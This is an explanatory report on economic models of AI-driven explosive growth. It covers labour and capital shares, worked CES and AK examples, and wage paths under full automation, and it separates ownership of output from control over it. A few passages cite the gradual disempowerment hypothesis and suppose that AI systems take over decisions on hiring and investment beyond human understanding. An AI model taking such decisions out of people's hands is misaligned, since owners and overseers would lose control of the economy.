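# Explosive Growth from AI: Who Receives the Output and Who Controls It

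## Output, income, ownership and control in a growth model

Explosive growth is growth in economic output at a yearly rate that keeps rising or reaches many times its historical level. The Industrial Revolution raised the world's growth rate from near zero to over 2% a year. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) surveys models in which artificial intelligence (AI) could cause another jump in the rate or make it rise forever. Physics rules out an endless rise, so the paper takes models of an endless rise to describe an economy that follows this path until land, energy or some other input runs short. In most of the models surveyed, growth speeds up because machines can do people's work, so the economy can expand its workforce by building more machines.

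Such an economy would produce a great deal, but people would not necessarily receive the output or decide how to use it.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these systems serve people fairly well today in large part because they depend on human labour and thought, and that this dependence weakens once machines supply both. Workers' share of income falls in this argument, as it does in the growth models, but the paper extends the argument to who makes decisions.

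### Dividing output between labour and capital

A growth model starts from a production function, a formula that gives the economy's total output for any quantities of inputs. Economists call the inputs factors of production. The simplest version has two, labour L and capital K, and one kind of output Y:

Y = F(K, L)

Capital here means machines, buildings and software, and in models of automation also robots and AI systems. Most models assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both labour and capital doubles output.

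The marginal product of a factor is the extra output that one more unit of it brings while everything else stays the same. These models usually assume that firms pay each factor its marginal product. The reasoning is about competition. If one firm pays a worker less than the worker adds to output, another firm can gain by offering more. With constant returns, a theorem of Euler's then guarantees that the payments exhaust output exactly:

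wage × L + rental rate of capital × K = Y

Dividing each payment by Y gives the factor shares. The labour share is the fraction of income that workers receive for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that owners receive for the use of their capital. Trammell and Korinek describe the capital share as what accrues to "the owners of capital", without specifying who they are. The mathematics does not require this detail, so the owners could be everyone, one family or a government.

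The labour share also depends on how pay is set. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) allows for employers with enough market power to pay workers less than they add to revenue. In the paper's formula for the labour share, this gap lowers the share directly, even if technology doesn't change. A falling labour share can therefore have causes other than automation.

Workers' share of output has been falling in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of 53.0% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The series covers about 76% of gross domestic product and excludes government and owner-occupied housing, among other things.

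The measured level of the labour share depends partly on how self-employment income is divided between labour and capital. In Karabarbounis's example, an Uber driver earns both a wage for driving and a return on the car, but the tax authorities see only the total. The official series assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly wage as employees, while other measures divide the income differently and produce different levels. Pooling six measures, Karabarbounis finds that the labour share fell by about 5 percentage points between 1929 and 2022, or about 7 points from 1946. Kulveit and colleagues, who use a broader measure, describe the share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. That description is generous, but the recorded decline is small compared with what models of full automation predict, which in many cases is a labour share of zero.

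### A worked example

How capital's and labour's shares of income change as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 2% more capital relative to labour, the elasticity is 2.

The elasticity of substitution also determines how relative prices respond to changes in relative quantities. When capital becomes 1% more abundant relative to labour, its relative price falls by 1% divided by the elasticity. If the elasticity is below one, the price falls by a larger percentage than the quantity rises, so capital owners receive a smaller share of income even though they have more capital. Economists call such factors gross complements. If the elasticity is above one, the price falls by a smaller percentage, capital owners' share grows, and the factors are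 called gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek illustrate complements with food, which took up a larger part of people's income when it was much scarcer because other goods could not replace it.

A production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) keeps this number fixed whatever the quantities. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a more technical review that they revised in September 2025, use a weighted version. Without its technology terms it reads:

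Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on capital, and ρ = (ε − 1)/ε restates the elasticity ε in a form that suits the formula. The wage is the derivative of output with respect to labour:

wage = (1 − a) · Y^(1 − ρ) · L^(ρ − 1)

In this example, capital and labour have equal weights (a = ½), labour is fixed at one unit, and capital rises from 1 to 100. At the start, output is 1, the wage is 0.5 and the labour share is 50%, whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

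With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½. The square root of 100 is 10, so output becomes (½ × 10 + ½)² = 5.5² = 30.25. The wage is half the square root of output, or 2.75. Workers earn five and a half times as much as before, but their share of income has fallen from 50% to 9%.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. Output becomes 1/(½ × 0.01 + ½), which is 1.98, the wage is 1.96, and the labour share rises to 99%. A hundredfold increase in capital less than doubles output, and no amount of capital can raise it above 2, because labour is the bottleneck.

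| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Capital income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2.75 | 27.5 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |

The wage and the labour share can thus move in opposite directions. Workers who receive 9% of income in the third row are better off than workers who receive 99% in the first. If capital rises to 10,000 at an elasticity of 2, the wage rises to 25.25 while the labour share falls to just below 1%. The wage stays at 0.5 throughout only when capital and labour are perfect substitutes, because extra machines then do not make a worker more productive.

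The wage does not fall below its starting point in any row of the table. This reflects a general property of models with two factors and constant returns. Trammell and Korinek show that more capital never lowers the marginal product of labour in such models. The property no longer holds once a model includes scarce land, or a technology that draws capital away from the equipment that workers use, so the table does not guarantee that wages won't fall.

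Its lower half does not describe the present economy either. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity at one or below, based on a 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues of the existing estimates. They think any recent rise in the capital share is modest and easily explained by other forces. They expect AI to raise the elasticity well above one if it becomes good enough to replace workers in general.

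### From factors to persons

The functional distribution of income is the split between wages and capital income, and the personal distribution is the split among individuals or households. According to the essay *Inequality of What Among Whom?*, English-language economic theory followed David Ricardo for nearly 150 years and studied the shares of labour, land and capital, and the mainstream turned to the personal distribution only in the 1960s and early 1970s.

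Deriving the second distribution from the first requires knowing who owns what. Suppose a hundred people live in the economy of the third row, and each supplies one hundredth of the labour and earns 0.0275 in wages. If each also owns one hundredth of the capital, each receives a further 0.275, and everyone has the same income of 0.3025, even though labour's share of output is 9%. If one person owns all the capital instead, that person receives about 27.5, or 91% of output, and the other ninety-nine live on their wages, which are one eleventh of what they would have had under equal ownership. The production function, the wage and the factor shares are the same in both cases.

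Karabarbounis notes that people often treat the labour share as a measure of inequality because households differ more in their capital than in their earnings from work. He also warns that it may be a poor measure, because workers too receive dividends and interest, and labourers and capitalists need not be separate groups. Atkinson (2009), in *Factor shares*, still counts understanding personal inequality among the reasons to study factor shares, along with linking national accounts to household incomes and judging whether different sources of income are fair. The two positions are compatible, since a falling labour share does make incomes more unequal if capital is unequally held and stays so. The production function, however, does not determine who holds the capital, so that condition has to be established separately.

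Many growth models skip this step by assuming a representative household, which stands for everyone and owns all the labour and capital. It receives both wages and capital income, so a shift from one to the other does not change its total income. This assumption does not require actual households to be equal. Caselli and Ventura (2000), in *A representative consumer theory of distribution*, add differences between consumers to models of this kind and find that the assumption by itself places very few restrictions on the distribution of wealth and income. Total output can follow the same path while some households grow richer relative to others, or while households change places in the ranking. A model with a representative household is therefore consistent with either version of the hundred-person economy and gives no reason to expect one over the other.

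### From ownership to control

Ownership here means a legally recognised claim to an asset and the income it earns. Control means the actual power to decide how the asset or its output is used. A person who owns and runs a shop has both, but for much of the capital in a modern economy, one party has ownership and another has control.

If the hundred people with equal holdings in the earlier example moved all the capital into a trust with themselves as equal beneficiaries, each would still receive 0.3025, but a trustee would decide which machines to buy, which factories to close and how much to reinvest. A pension fund works similarly. Its members have a claim to retirement income, while trustees and hired managers choose the investments and usually vote the shares. The law limits how they may use this power, and a court can remove a trustee who abuses it. Members who can replace the trustees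 in practice keep some indirect control. Without that power, they depend on the trustees' good conduct, even though their income may be exactly the same.

Companies also separate income from control. Karabarbounis describes an economy that produces 100 dollars of output. Firms pay 60 dollars to workers and earn 40 in profit, of which they pay out 20 as dividends and spend 20 on new capital goods. He uses the example to settle whether investment belongs in the income total, but it also bears on control. All 40 dollars count as capital income, and the shareholders own the firms that earn it. In an ordinary large company, however, management proposes how much to pay out and chooses the capital goods. If firms paid out 30 dollars and invested 10, the labour share would still be 60%, so factor shares do not reflect a change in who controls the 10 dollars moved from investment to dividends.

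Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish the effect of AI on the distribution of income from the possibility that AI systems take over decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. In principle, people could go on collecting dividends from firms whose decisions they no longer make or understand.

### Three senses of neutrality

A growth model can be neutral about distribution in any of three senses, and being neutral in one does not make it neutral in the others.

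- Its growth result does not depend on who owns the capital.
- It does not fix the factor shares.
- It contains nothing about control.

Whether ownership affects growth depends largely on saving, because saving turns today's output into tomorrow's capital. In the hundred-person economy, suppose everyone saves 20% of income. Total saving is then 6.05 and the capital stock grows at the same pace, whoever owns the capital. Suppose instead that one person saves 40% and the other ninety-nine save 5%. Total saving is about 1.6 if everyone owns an equal share of the capital, but about 11.1 if the person who saves 40% owns all of it. A model that assumes one saving rate for everyone rules out this effect of ownership on growth. Even where ownership matters, it may change only the pace of growth and not whether growth accelerates, so these two effects need to be checked separately.

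The second sense concerns how far a model's technology determines the labour share. A production function with an unspecified elasticity does not determine it. Once the elasticity and the quantities are given, and firms pay marginal products, the labour share of income before taxes and transfers is fixed. In the third row of the table it is 9%, whoever owns the capital. A government can still tax capital income and distribute the revenue to everyone, which changes what people receive without changing what the factors earned.

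In the third sense, most growth models are neutral almost by default. They may include a decision-maker, such as a household that chooses how much to save, but they assume that owners decide rather than deriving it. A model that gives every decision to the owner cannot represent a trustee, a manager or an AI system whose choices differ from what the owner wants.

All three tests apply to each of the models and arguments below. The CES example is neutral in the first sense because it takes the amount of capital as given, and in the third because it includes no decisions. It is no longer neutral in the second sense once someone assigns a value to the elasticity.

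## The standard explosive-growth model: automating production and research

The CES example took the amount of capital as given. A growth model adds an equation for how capital changes over time. At present, adding capital cannot sustain growth by itself, because labour is the bottleneck. Growth in rich countries has instead depended on technology that raises workers' productivity by about 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek ask what happens once capital replaces labour well enough to remove that limit.

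### Machines that build machines

The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which a machine can do anything a worker can:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is the yearly output of one machine and B the yearly output of one worker. If output takes the form of new machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. People save a fraction s of output, which becomes new machines, and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year:

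yearly change in K = sY − dK

When machines do nearly all the work, Y is close to AK. Economists call this an AK economy. Putting AK in place of Y and dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

growth rate = sA − d

Suppose that each year a machine produces output equal to its own value (A = 1), people save 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out. The economy then grows by 15% a year and doubles in under five years. The growth rate stays constant because the millionth machine adds as much output as the first.

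The table follows such an economy from a starting point where workers earn 60 and machines earn 40, numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Technology and the number of workers stay fixed.

| Year | Output | Growth rate | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 18.0% | 60 | 60% |
| 10 | 518 | 15.6% | 60 | 11.6% |
| 20 | 2,390 | 15.1% | 60 | 2.5% |
| 30 | 10,782 | 15.0% | 60 | 0.6% |

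The labour share falls almost to zero while growth slows slightly. Growth starts above 15% only because savings out of wages are large compared with the small initial stock of machines. Full automation without technical progress therefore takes the labour share to zero without accelerating growth. With A = 0.35, growth settles at only 2% a year, about the usual rate in rich countries, and the labour share still goes to zero, but more slowly.

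*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets a higher threshold for explosive growth than 15%. World output in a year must exceed 130% of its highest earlier level, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. The paper shows that an economy could grow this fast without technical progress. In its model, output depends on workers and capital, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and "workers" includes AI systems, which investors can buy. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware and electricity for one human-equivalent AI worker would cost roughly $15,000, assuming AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy that saves at least 20% of output grows by more than 30% a year.

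The word "labour" can also be misleading in that model. The exponent of 0.7 means that human and AI workers together always earn 70% of income. If AI workers outnumbered people ten to one and each did the same work, people would earn one eleventh of that 70%, or about 6% of income. The other 64% would go to the owners of the AI systems, so this report counts it as capital income.

### When machines keep improving

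Now let A rise at a rate g. The growth rate of output becomes

g + sA − d

and this increases with A. If A starts at 1 and improves by 2% a year, with saving and wear as before, output first grows at 17% a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 37%. After another 35 years it is 77%. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date.

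Trammell and Korinek give a reason to expect A to rise. As long as labour is the bottleneck, inventors profit most from making workers more productive. Once capital can expand without workers, improving machines becomes more profitable, so research effort shifts to machines.

### When capital does the research

So far A has improved at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. If machines also do the research that improves A, better technology raises output, more output can be invested in more machines, and more machines do more research, which improves A further. Under some conditions this loop produces what Aghion and colleagues call a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

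For example, suppose the growth rate of A is 2% when A is 1, and rises in proportion to A. The solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t), with t in years. A reaches 2 after 25 years, 4 after another 12.5, and 8 after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Under Type I growth, by contrast, the technology itself doubles at regular intervals, so it is finite at every date.

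The catch is that new ideas may become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek set this difficulty against the feedback from capital in two relations, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

Y ∝ A·K^α

growth rate of A ∝ K^ξ / A^β

A 1% increase in capital raises output by α% and speeds up research by ξ%. A 1% improvement in technology slows further research by β%, because the easier discoveries are gone. If capital grows in line with output, the first relation becomes K ∝ A·K^α, and solving for K gives

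K ∝ A^(1/(1 − α))

Substituting this into the second relation leaves technology as the only variable:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1 − α) − β)

If the exponent is positive, better technology means faster progress, and output becomes infinite in finite time. If it is zero, the growth rate is constant. If it is negative, growth fades unless the population grows.

When capital does all the research, ξ equals λ, which measures how much faster research goes with more researchers. λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The condition for an explosion is then λ/β > 1 − α. How hard this is to meet depends on how much of the production of goods is automated.

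| Production of goods | α | λ/β needed for a finite-time explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is the bottleneck | 0 | Above 1 |
| Elasticity of one, capital share of a third | 1/3 | Above 2/3 |
| Elasticity of one, capital share of 70% | 0.7 | Above 0.3 |
| Capital can replace labour throughout | 1 | Any positive value |

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in different notation. Like Trammell and Korinek, they draw on a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies a ratio of about one third for the economy as a whole. At that ratio, growth is explosive if capital's exponent in production is above roughly 0.68, about twice the recent capital share in most economies.

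Trammell and Korinek cite a higher ratio, about three fifths, from work that accounts for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people entered the field. That decline need not affect AI, since a laboratory could run many copies of its best model. The ratio is about five for semiconductors, assuming the industry did not benefit from advances elsewhere, and appears to be above one for AI software. These single-industry figures can't be applied to the whole economy, but they explain why many people expect explosive growth to begin in computing.

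With the economy-wide ratio of one third and labour still the bottleneck in production, automating research permanently raises long-run technology growth only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. The temporary effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The computing power of those chips has doubled about every ten months. Such a burst of research might lead to machines that can take over production, and the acceleration would then last.

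### Limits on the explosion

Aghion and colleagues discuss several reasons why growth might not explode even if AI is very capable. Some essential task may resist automation. Good ideas may run out, however capable the researchers are. Or machines may perform every task but be unable to improve some of them much, just as physical limits cap the efficiency of power plants. If tasks are complements, the task that improves most slowly then limits the economy's growth. Computers became about 10^11 times faster after the Second World War, but economic growth did not accelerate.

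Their last objection is that very rapid innovation could make research unprofitable. An inventor earns money from an innovation only until a better one replaces it. If innovations follow one another almost immediately, nobody can recover the cost of human work on the next one, and growth tapers off even though the technology would allow it to continue. Whether growth continues therefore depends on who can claim the income from an idea, which the simpler models leave out.

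Land and natural resources also affect both growth and the distribution of income. Trammell and Korinek first assume that resources always earn 5% of income. In a fully automated economy with steady technical progress, this prevents the growth rate from rising forever, but output still grows twenty times as fast as technology. This is the second case in which the labour share goes to zero without growth continuing to accelerate. If resources are instead gross complements to machines and nothing makes the resources more productive, growth eventually stops and the resource share of income rises to one. Almost all income would then go to the owners of land and natural resources instead of the owners of machines.

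### Explosive growth with a steady labour share

The separation works in the other direction too. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy in which capital performs half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, with people doing the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so each task always earns the same fraction of income. In the notation above, α and ξ are both ½. If β is also ½, the exponent is ½/½ − ½ = ½. It is positive, so output diverges in finite time, while workers in goods production receive half of the income throughout. (The published proof that such an economy explodes contained a mistake. Jones's annotated copy credits Trammell with finding it and supplying a correct proof.)

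Trammell and Korinek describe another route to rapid growth, without automated research. In their model, machines can reproduce themselves without workers, but making consumer goods takes both machines and workers, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. As machines multiply, consumer goods output grows quickly, and workers' share of the income from those goods stays constant. If machines also improve, consumption growth accelerates.

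Both examples rely on an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat their own example as an edge case and expect labour's share of income to fall toward zero when automated production causes rapid growth. That is a reasonable forecast about technology, but it is a separate claim from the growth result and needs its own evidence.

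A preference for human workers could also preserve labour's share of income while the output of everything else kept doubling. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham considers whether people might keep paying extra for human teachers or therapists even when machines do the job equally well. He doubts the preference would be strong, since people have spent two centuries replacing local tailors and musicians with factory clothes and recordings.

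### Why automating 13% of tasks might be enough

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the feedback loop to several research sectors that improve one another's productivity. For instance, better chips make AI research cheaper, and better AI speeds up chip design. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

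*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 13% of the tasks workers perform would be enough for explosive growth if it happened equally in all sectors. The calculation uses the present labour share, the share of tasks that AI takes over in each sector, and the rate at which research returns diminish. The figures for research returns come from the study by Bloom and colleagues and a 2024 study of progress in language models.

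The production function combines tasks with an elasticity of one. For a single kind of good, it has this form:

Y = A · K^α · M^(f(1 − α)) · L^((1 − f)(1 − α))

M is the stock of AI workers, and f is the fraction of workers' former tasks that they have taken over. Both K and M can grow through investment. If AI takes over the same fraction of research tasks, the earlier condition for an explosion becomes

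f · λ/β > (1 − f)(1 − α)

With a labour share of 60% before automation and the economy-wide λ/β of one third, f has to exceed 64%. With the semiconductor ratio of five, it has to exceed only about 11%. This one-sector arithmetic shows why the threshold can be so low, although Davidson and colleagues obtain their 13% by a different method. The threshold depends heavily on fast-improving sectors and on how far their progress spreads. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

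The production function implies that workers can still receive a large share of income during explosive growth. They keep the income from the 87% of tasks they still perform, so a labour share of 60% would fall to about 52%. If automation stopped there, the share would stay at 52% while growth exploded.

An elasticity of one also rules out bottlenecks, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this matters. If human tasks are complements to automated ones, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the extra growth fades. The labour share would then rise, as it did in the CES example with an elasticity of 0.5. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but 13% is then no longer the relevant figure, because automation has to continue.

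If the economy is only slightly above the threshold, output might still take many decades to diverge. The much faster scenario, with a singularity within six years, assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and it leaves out bottlenecks.

### How close the economy is

These effects are large enough that we can look for early signs of them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, builds a model around the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. A fall like that will eventually raise growth enormously if information can easily replace labour, energy and materials, but otherwise cheaper computing will matter less and less. Nordhaus proposes several tests for the United States and concludes that the singularity is not near.

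*Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a test of whether capital's share of income is approaching 100%. This test can detect an explosion driven by automated production, but it could miss one driven by research in an economy like that of Davidson and colleagues, where the capital share rises by only a few points. The record-low American labour share in 2026 is weak evidence for either kind of explosion because it could have other causes.

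Trammell and Korinek report that extending Nordhaus's tests to 2025 does not change the conclusion, and that the supply chains for robots and computers show little sign of self-replicating capital either. But they warn that if AI takes over research before production, economic statistics may show almost nothing until shortly before growth accelerates. They cite two partly speculative calibrations, one of them Epoch AI's GATE model, in which near-complete automation of research could arrive within several years.

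The inputs to AI research are growing fast. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, and report that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. It is harder to establish whether such progress can sustain itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual method compares the past growth of algorithm quality with the growth of the research inputs behind it. If quality grew faster than the inputs, progress would accelerate if AI systems running these algorithms did the research.

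This method uses data from a period when people did the research to estimate how strong the loop would be after full automation, so it can't show that the loop already runs without people. It may also overstate a future loop's strength if experiments have to happen one after another, or if AI research needs data that only activity in the wider economy can supply. Trammell and Korinek raise both possibilities but don't resolve them.

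### Does it matter who owns the machines?

In the hundred-person economy, ownership made no difference to total saving when everyone saved the same fraction of income. The same reasoning carries over to an economy whose capital grows year after year. Let s be the fraction that everyone saves, and k the number of machines one person owns. That person's capital changes each year by

s(Ak + wage) − dk

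Adding this up over everyone gives s(AK + BL) − dK, the equation for the whole economy, which doesn't depend on individual holdings. Output therefore follows the same path whether one person owns every machine or everyone owns an equal number. The same holds when A rises, and when capital does the research, as long as the fraction of capital that goes into research doesn't depend on who owns it.

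If nobody earns wages, every holding grows at the same rate, sA − d, so a person who starts with 40% of the capital always has 40%.

Wages change this somewhat. Suppose a hundred people live in the economy in the first table, each earning a wage of 0.6, and one of them owns all 40 machines at the start. The other ninety-nine save part of their wages and buy machines too. The original owner has about 40% of the capital after ten years, 35% after twenty, and 34% in the long run. By then wages are so small relative to capital income that the shares no longer move. If the owner had started with 4,000 machines, the final share would have been 98%. How equally capital is distributed in the long run therefore depends on how much capital exists, and who owns it, when wages become negligible.

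A model with a representative household does not show how income is distributed, because the household receives the average, which rises from 1 at the start to about 24 in year 20. In the version with one original owner, that person has an income of about 819 in year 20 and everyone else has about 16. Even this case is favourable to workers, because it assumes they save, and workers who saved nothing would still be living on 0.6.

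Erdil and Besiroglu's model of digital workers also uses one saving rate for the whole economy. They remark in passing that AI might raise saving by concentrating wealth among people who save a lot, but they don't model who those people are. Trammell and Korinek let owners choose how much to save as returns rise. Under the usual assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, owners don't cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating, so changes in saving affect how fast growth accelerates more than whether it does.

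Control enters these equations only through choices such as s, the fraction of output invested in new machines. In the example, raising s from 20% to 40% lifts long-run growth from 15% to 35% a year. At 100%, the economy would grow by 95% a year and produce nothing for anyone to consume. The machines' owners would have a legal claim to a fast-growing fortune, but they could spend it only if whoever set s left some output for consumption.

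## What workers earn after full automation: the Korinek-Suh and Restrepo models

In the earlier example of machines that build machines, total wages stayed at 60, even as output grew a hundredfold, because the model assumed that each worker adds a fixed amount to output. Whether people would earn more or less after full automation than they do now depends on how much a worker still adds to output when machines can do the same work.

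### A race between automation and saving

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine needs to do them. At any date, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and only people can do the rest. This limit rises exponentially. In the tasks machines can do, one unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour. The tasks are gross complements, so plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

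Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 10 units of capital and 1 unit of labour. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, each of those gets 0.2 units of capital, while each of the other 50 gets only 0.02 units of labour. Labour is scarce, and a worker earns far more than a machine. If machines can do 91 tasks, both amounts are about 0.11. Beyond that point the tasks reserved for people no longer need all the workers, and some of them have to work alongside machines for the same pay as a machine. Competition then brings every worker's wage down to that level. Output becomes

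Y = A(K + L)

and the wage and the return on a unit of capital both equal A.

The wage can collapse while some tasks still need people. With a fixed amount of capital, automation at first raises wages, because plentiful capital takes over tasks from scarce workers and the economy produces more. Further automation lowers wages, because workers crowd into fewer tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with 10 units of capital and tasks that are strong complements, the wage starts to fall when machines can do about 83% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, the wage has dropped by about 85%.

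Saving has the opposite effect because it adds capital, which makes labour scarce again and moves the point at which wages collapse closer to full automation. Whether that point moves fast enough to stay ahead of automation depends on how many very complex tasks there are.

Human work might have a maximum complexity because the brain's computing power is finite. If it does, machines eventually reach that maximum. Capital and labour are then perfect substitutes in every task, and the wage equals A however much people have saved. If complexity has no maximum, some tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh model this case with a Pareto distribution of task complexity, under which the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by a constant percentage each year. If the distribution has a thick tail, many tasks are extremely complex and the fraction shrinks slowly.

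With their parameter values, capital in an almost fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. Their formulas then give these long-run results:

| Yearly fall in the fraction of tasks left to people | Long-run wage growth | Long-run labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Above zero |
| 5% | 10% | Above zero |
| 14% | 8% | Zero |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse to A | Zero |

In the first two rows capital is plentiful, and faster automation raises wages because it puts more of that capital to use. Wage growth peaks at 18% when the fraction of human tasks falls by 9% a year. Above 9%, capital becomes the constraint. Above 18%, it can't keep up at all. (The published proposition gives a labour share of one for cases like the 14% row. Wages there grow more slowly than output, so the share must go to zero.)

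*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* takes the pace of automation as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) makes it depend on the data that production generates, which reverses part of the first paper's result. If tasks are complements, the economy shifts towards the tasks that people still do. But doing those tasks produces data that helps AI systems learn to automate them, so long-run wages stagnate. Wages grow without limit only if tasks are sufficiently substitutable.

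### The simulated paths

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. The two AGI scenarios base their timelines on the range of 5 to 20 years that AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The fraction of human tasks falls by 1% a year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
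| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Takes off earlier | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, with a long tail of hard tasks | Grows as capital accumulates | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values imply a wage of about 1.40, which falls 64% to 0.5 after the collapse. In the last scenario, the fall is temporary because some tasks still need people and the economy eventually accumulates enough capital to make labour scarce again.

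These simulations treat all workers as identical. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can perform. Machines overtake these workers one after another, so a shrinking group of highly skilled people can earn more and more while everyone else's wage falls to the return on capital, a split that an average wage would not show.

Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. In the baseline AGI scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth leaves automation alone for 14 years and then slows it down. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had. The model assumes the government can do this. In practice, the government would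 have to stop the owners of capital from making investments that grow more profitable every year.

### Restrepo's economy of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where wages end up when AGI exists and compute, the number of computations the economy can perform in a given time, grows without limit. He defines AGI as the ability to do any kind of work with a finite amount of compute, though doing so may still cost too much to be worthwhile.

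Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. For output to grow without limit, either the amount of bottleneck work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Such work may include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and defending a country. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work and without its price rising forever. This work might include crafts, hospitality, judicial work and academic economics.

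Machines eventually do at least some of every type of bottleneck work. If people alone did one type, the amount of it would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and an additional unit would become more and more valuable. Its value would eventually exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, and firms would start using it.

Once that has happened everywhere, a worker in a bottleneck task saves compute that firms can use elsewhere. If a machine needs ten units of compute to match one worker, that worker is worth exactly ten units. Human labour and machine compute then form a single pool. With Q for machine compute and H for all human labour, measured by the compute needed to replace it, output in an economy where all work is a bottleneck is

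Y = A(Q + H)

Output is linear in the pool because of constant returns to scale. Firms divide the pool among tasks in the best proportions, so doubling it doubles the input to every task and doubles output. Before AGI, extra compute might have been nearly useless without more workers, but after AGI each extra unit adds the same amount, A, to output, however few people there are.

The wage follows from the same formula. If one unit of compute adds $5,000 of output a year, a worker who does the work of ten units earns $50,000. Firms would not pay more, because they could use compute instead, and competition stops them from paying less. The wage does not depend on how much compute the economy has. People have a reason to specialise in whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace, because that task pays best.

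Supplementary work can keep people employed without raising their wages further. Firms leave this work to people only while hiring them costs less than the compute that would replace them, so wages stay below the cost of that compute.

The labour share is H/(Q + H), where Q is machine compute and H is the human equivalent. If Q is 999 times H, labour receives 0.1% of income, and even less if some work is supplementary. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate of 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers and estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for one brain. At the lower brain estimate, eight billion people provide about 8 × 10^25 operations per second, so compute would have to grow about 80 million times to reach the 999-to-1 ratio. That would take about 22 years if compute doubled every ten months, which Trammell and Korinek report as the recent pace for Nvidia's chips. Restrepo also cites a long-run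 limit of 10^54, at which the labour share would be indistinguishable from zero.

### When technology also improves

The wage stops growing in the model so far because technology is held constant. Restrepo also lets compute do scientific research, which raises the productivity of both machines and people. If compute grows by 30% a year and each 1% improvement in technology slows further research by 3%, his formulas give annual growth of 10% in technology and 40% in output. Wages also grow by 10% a year, because a worker still replaces the same amount of compute and that compute now produces more. Labour's share of output still falls towards zero, since output grows faster than wages.

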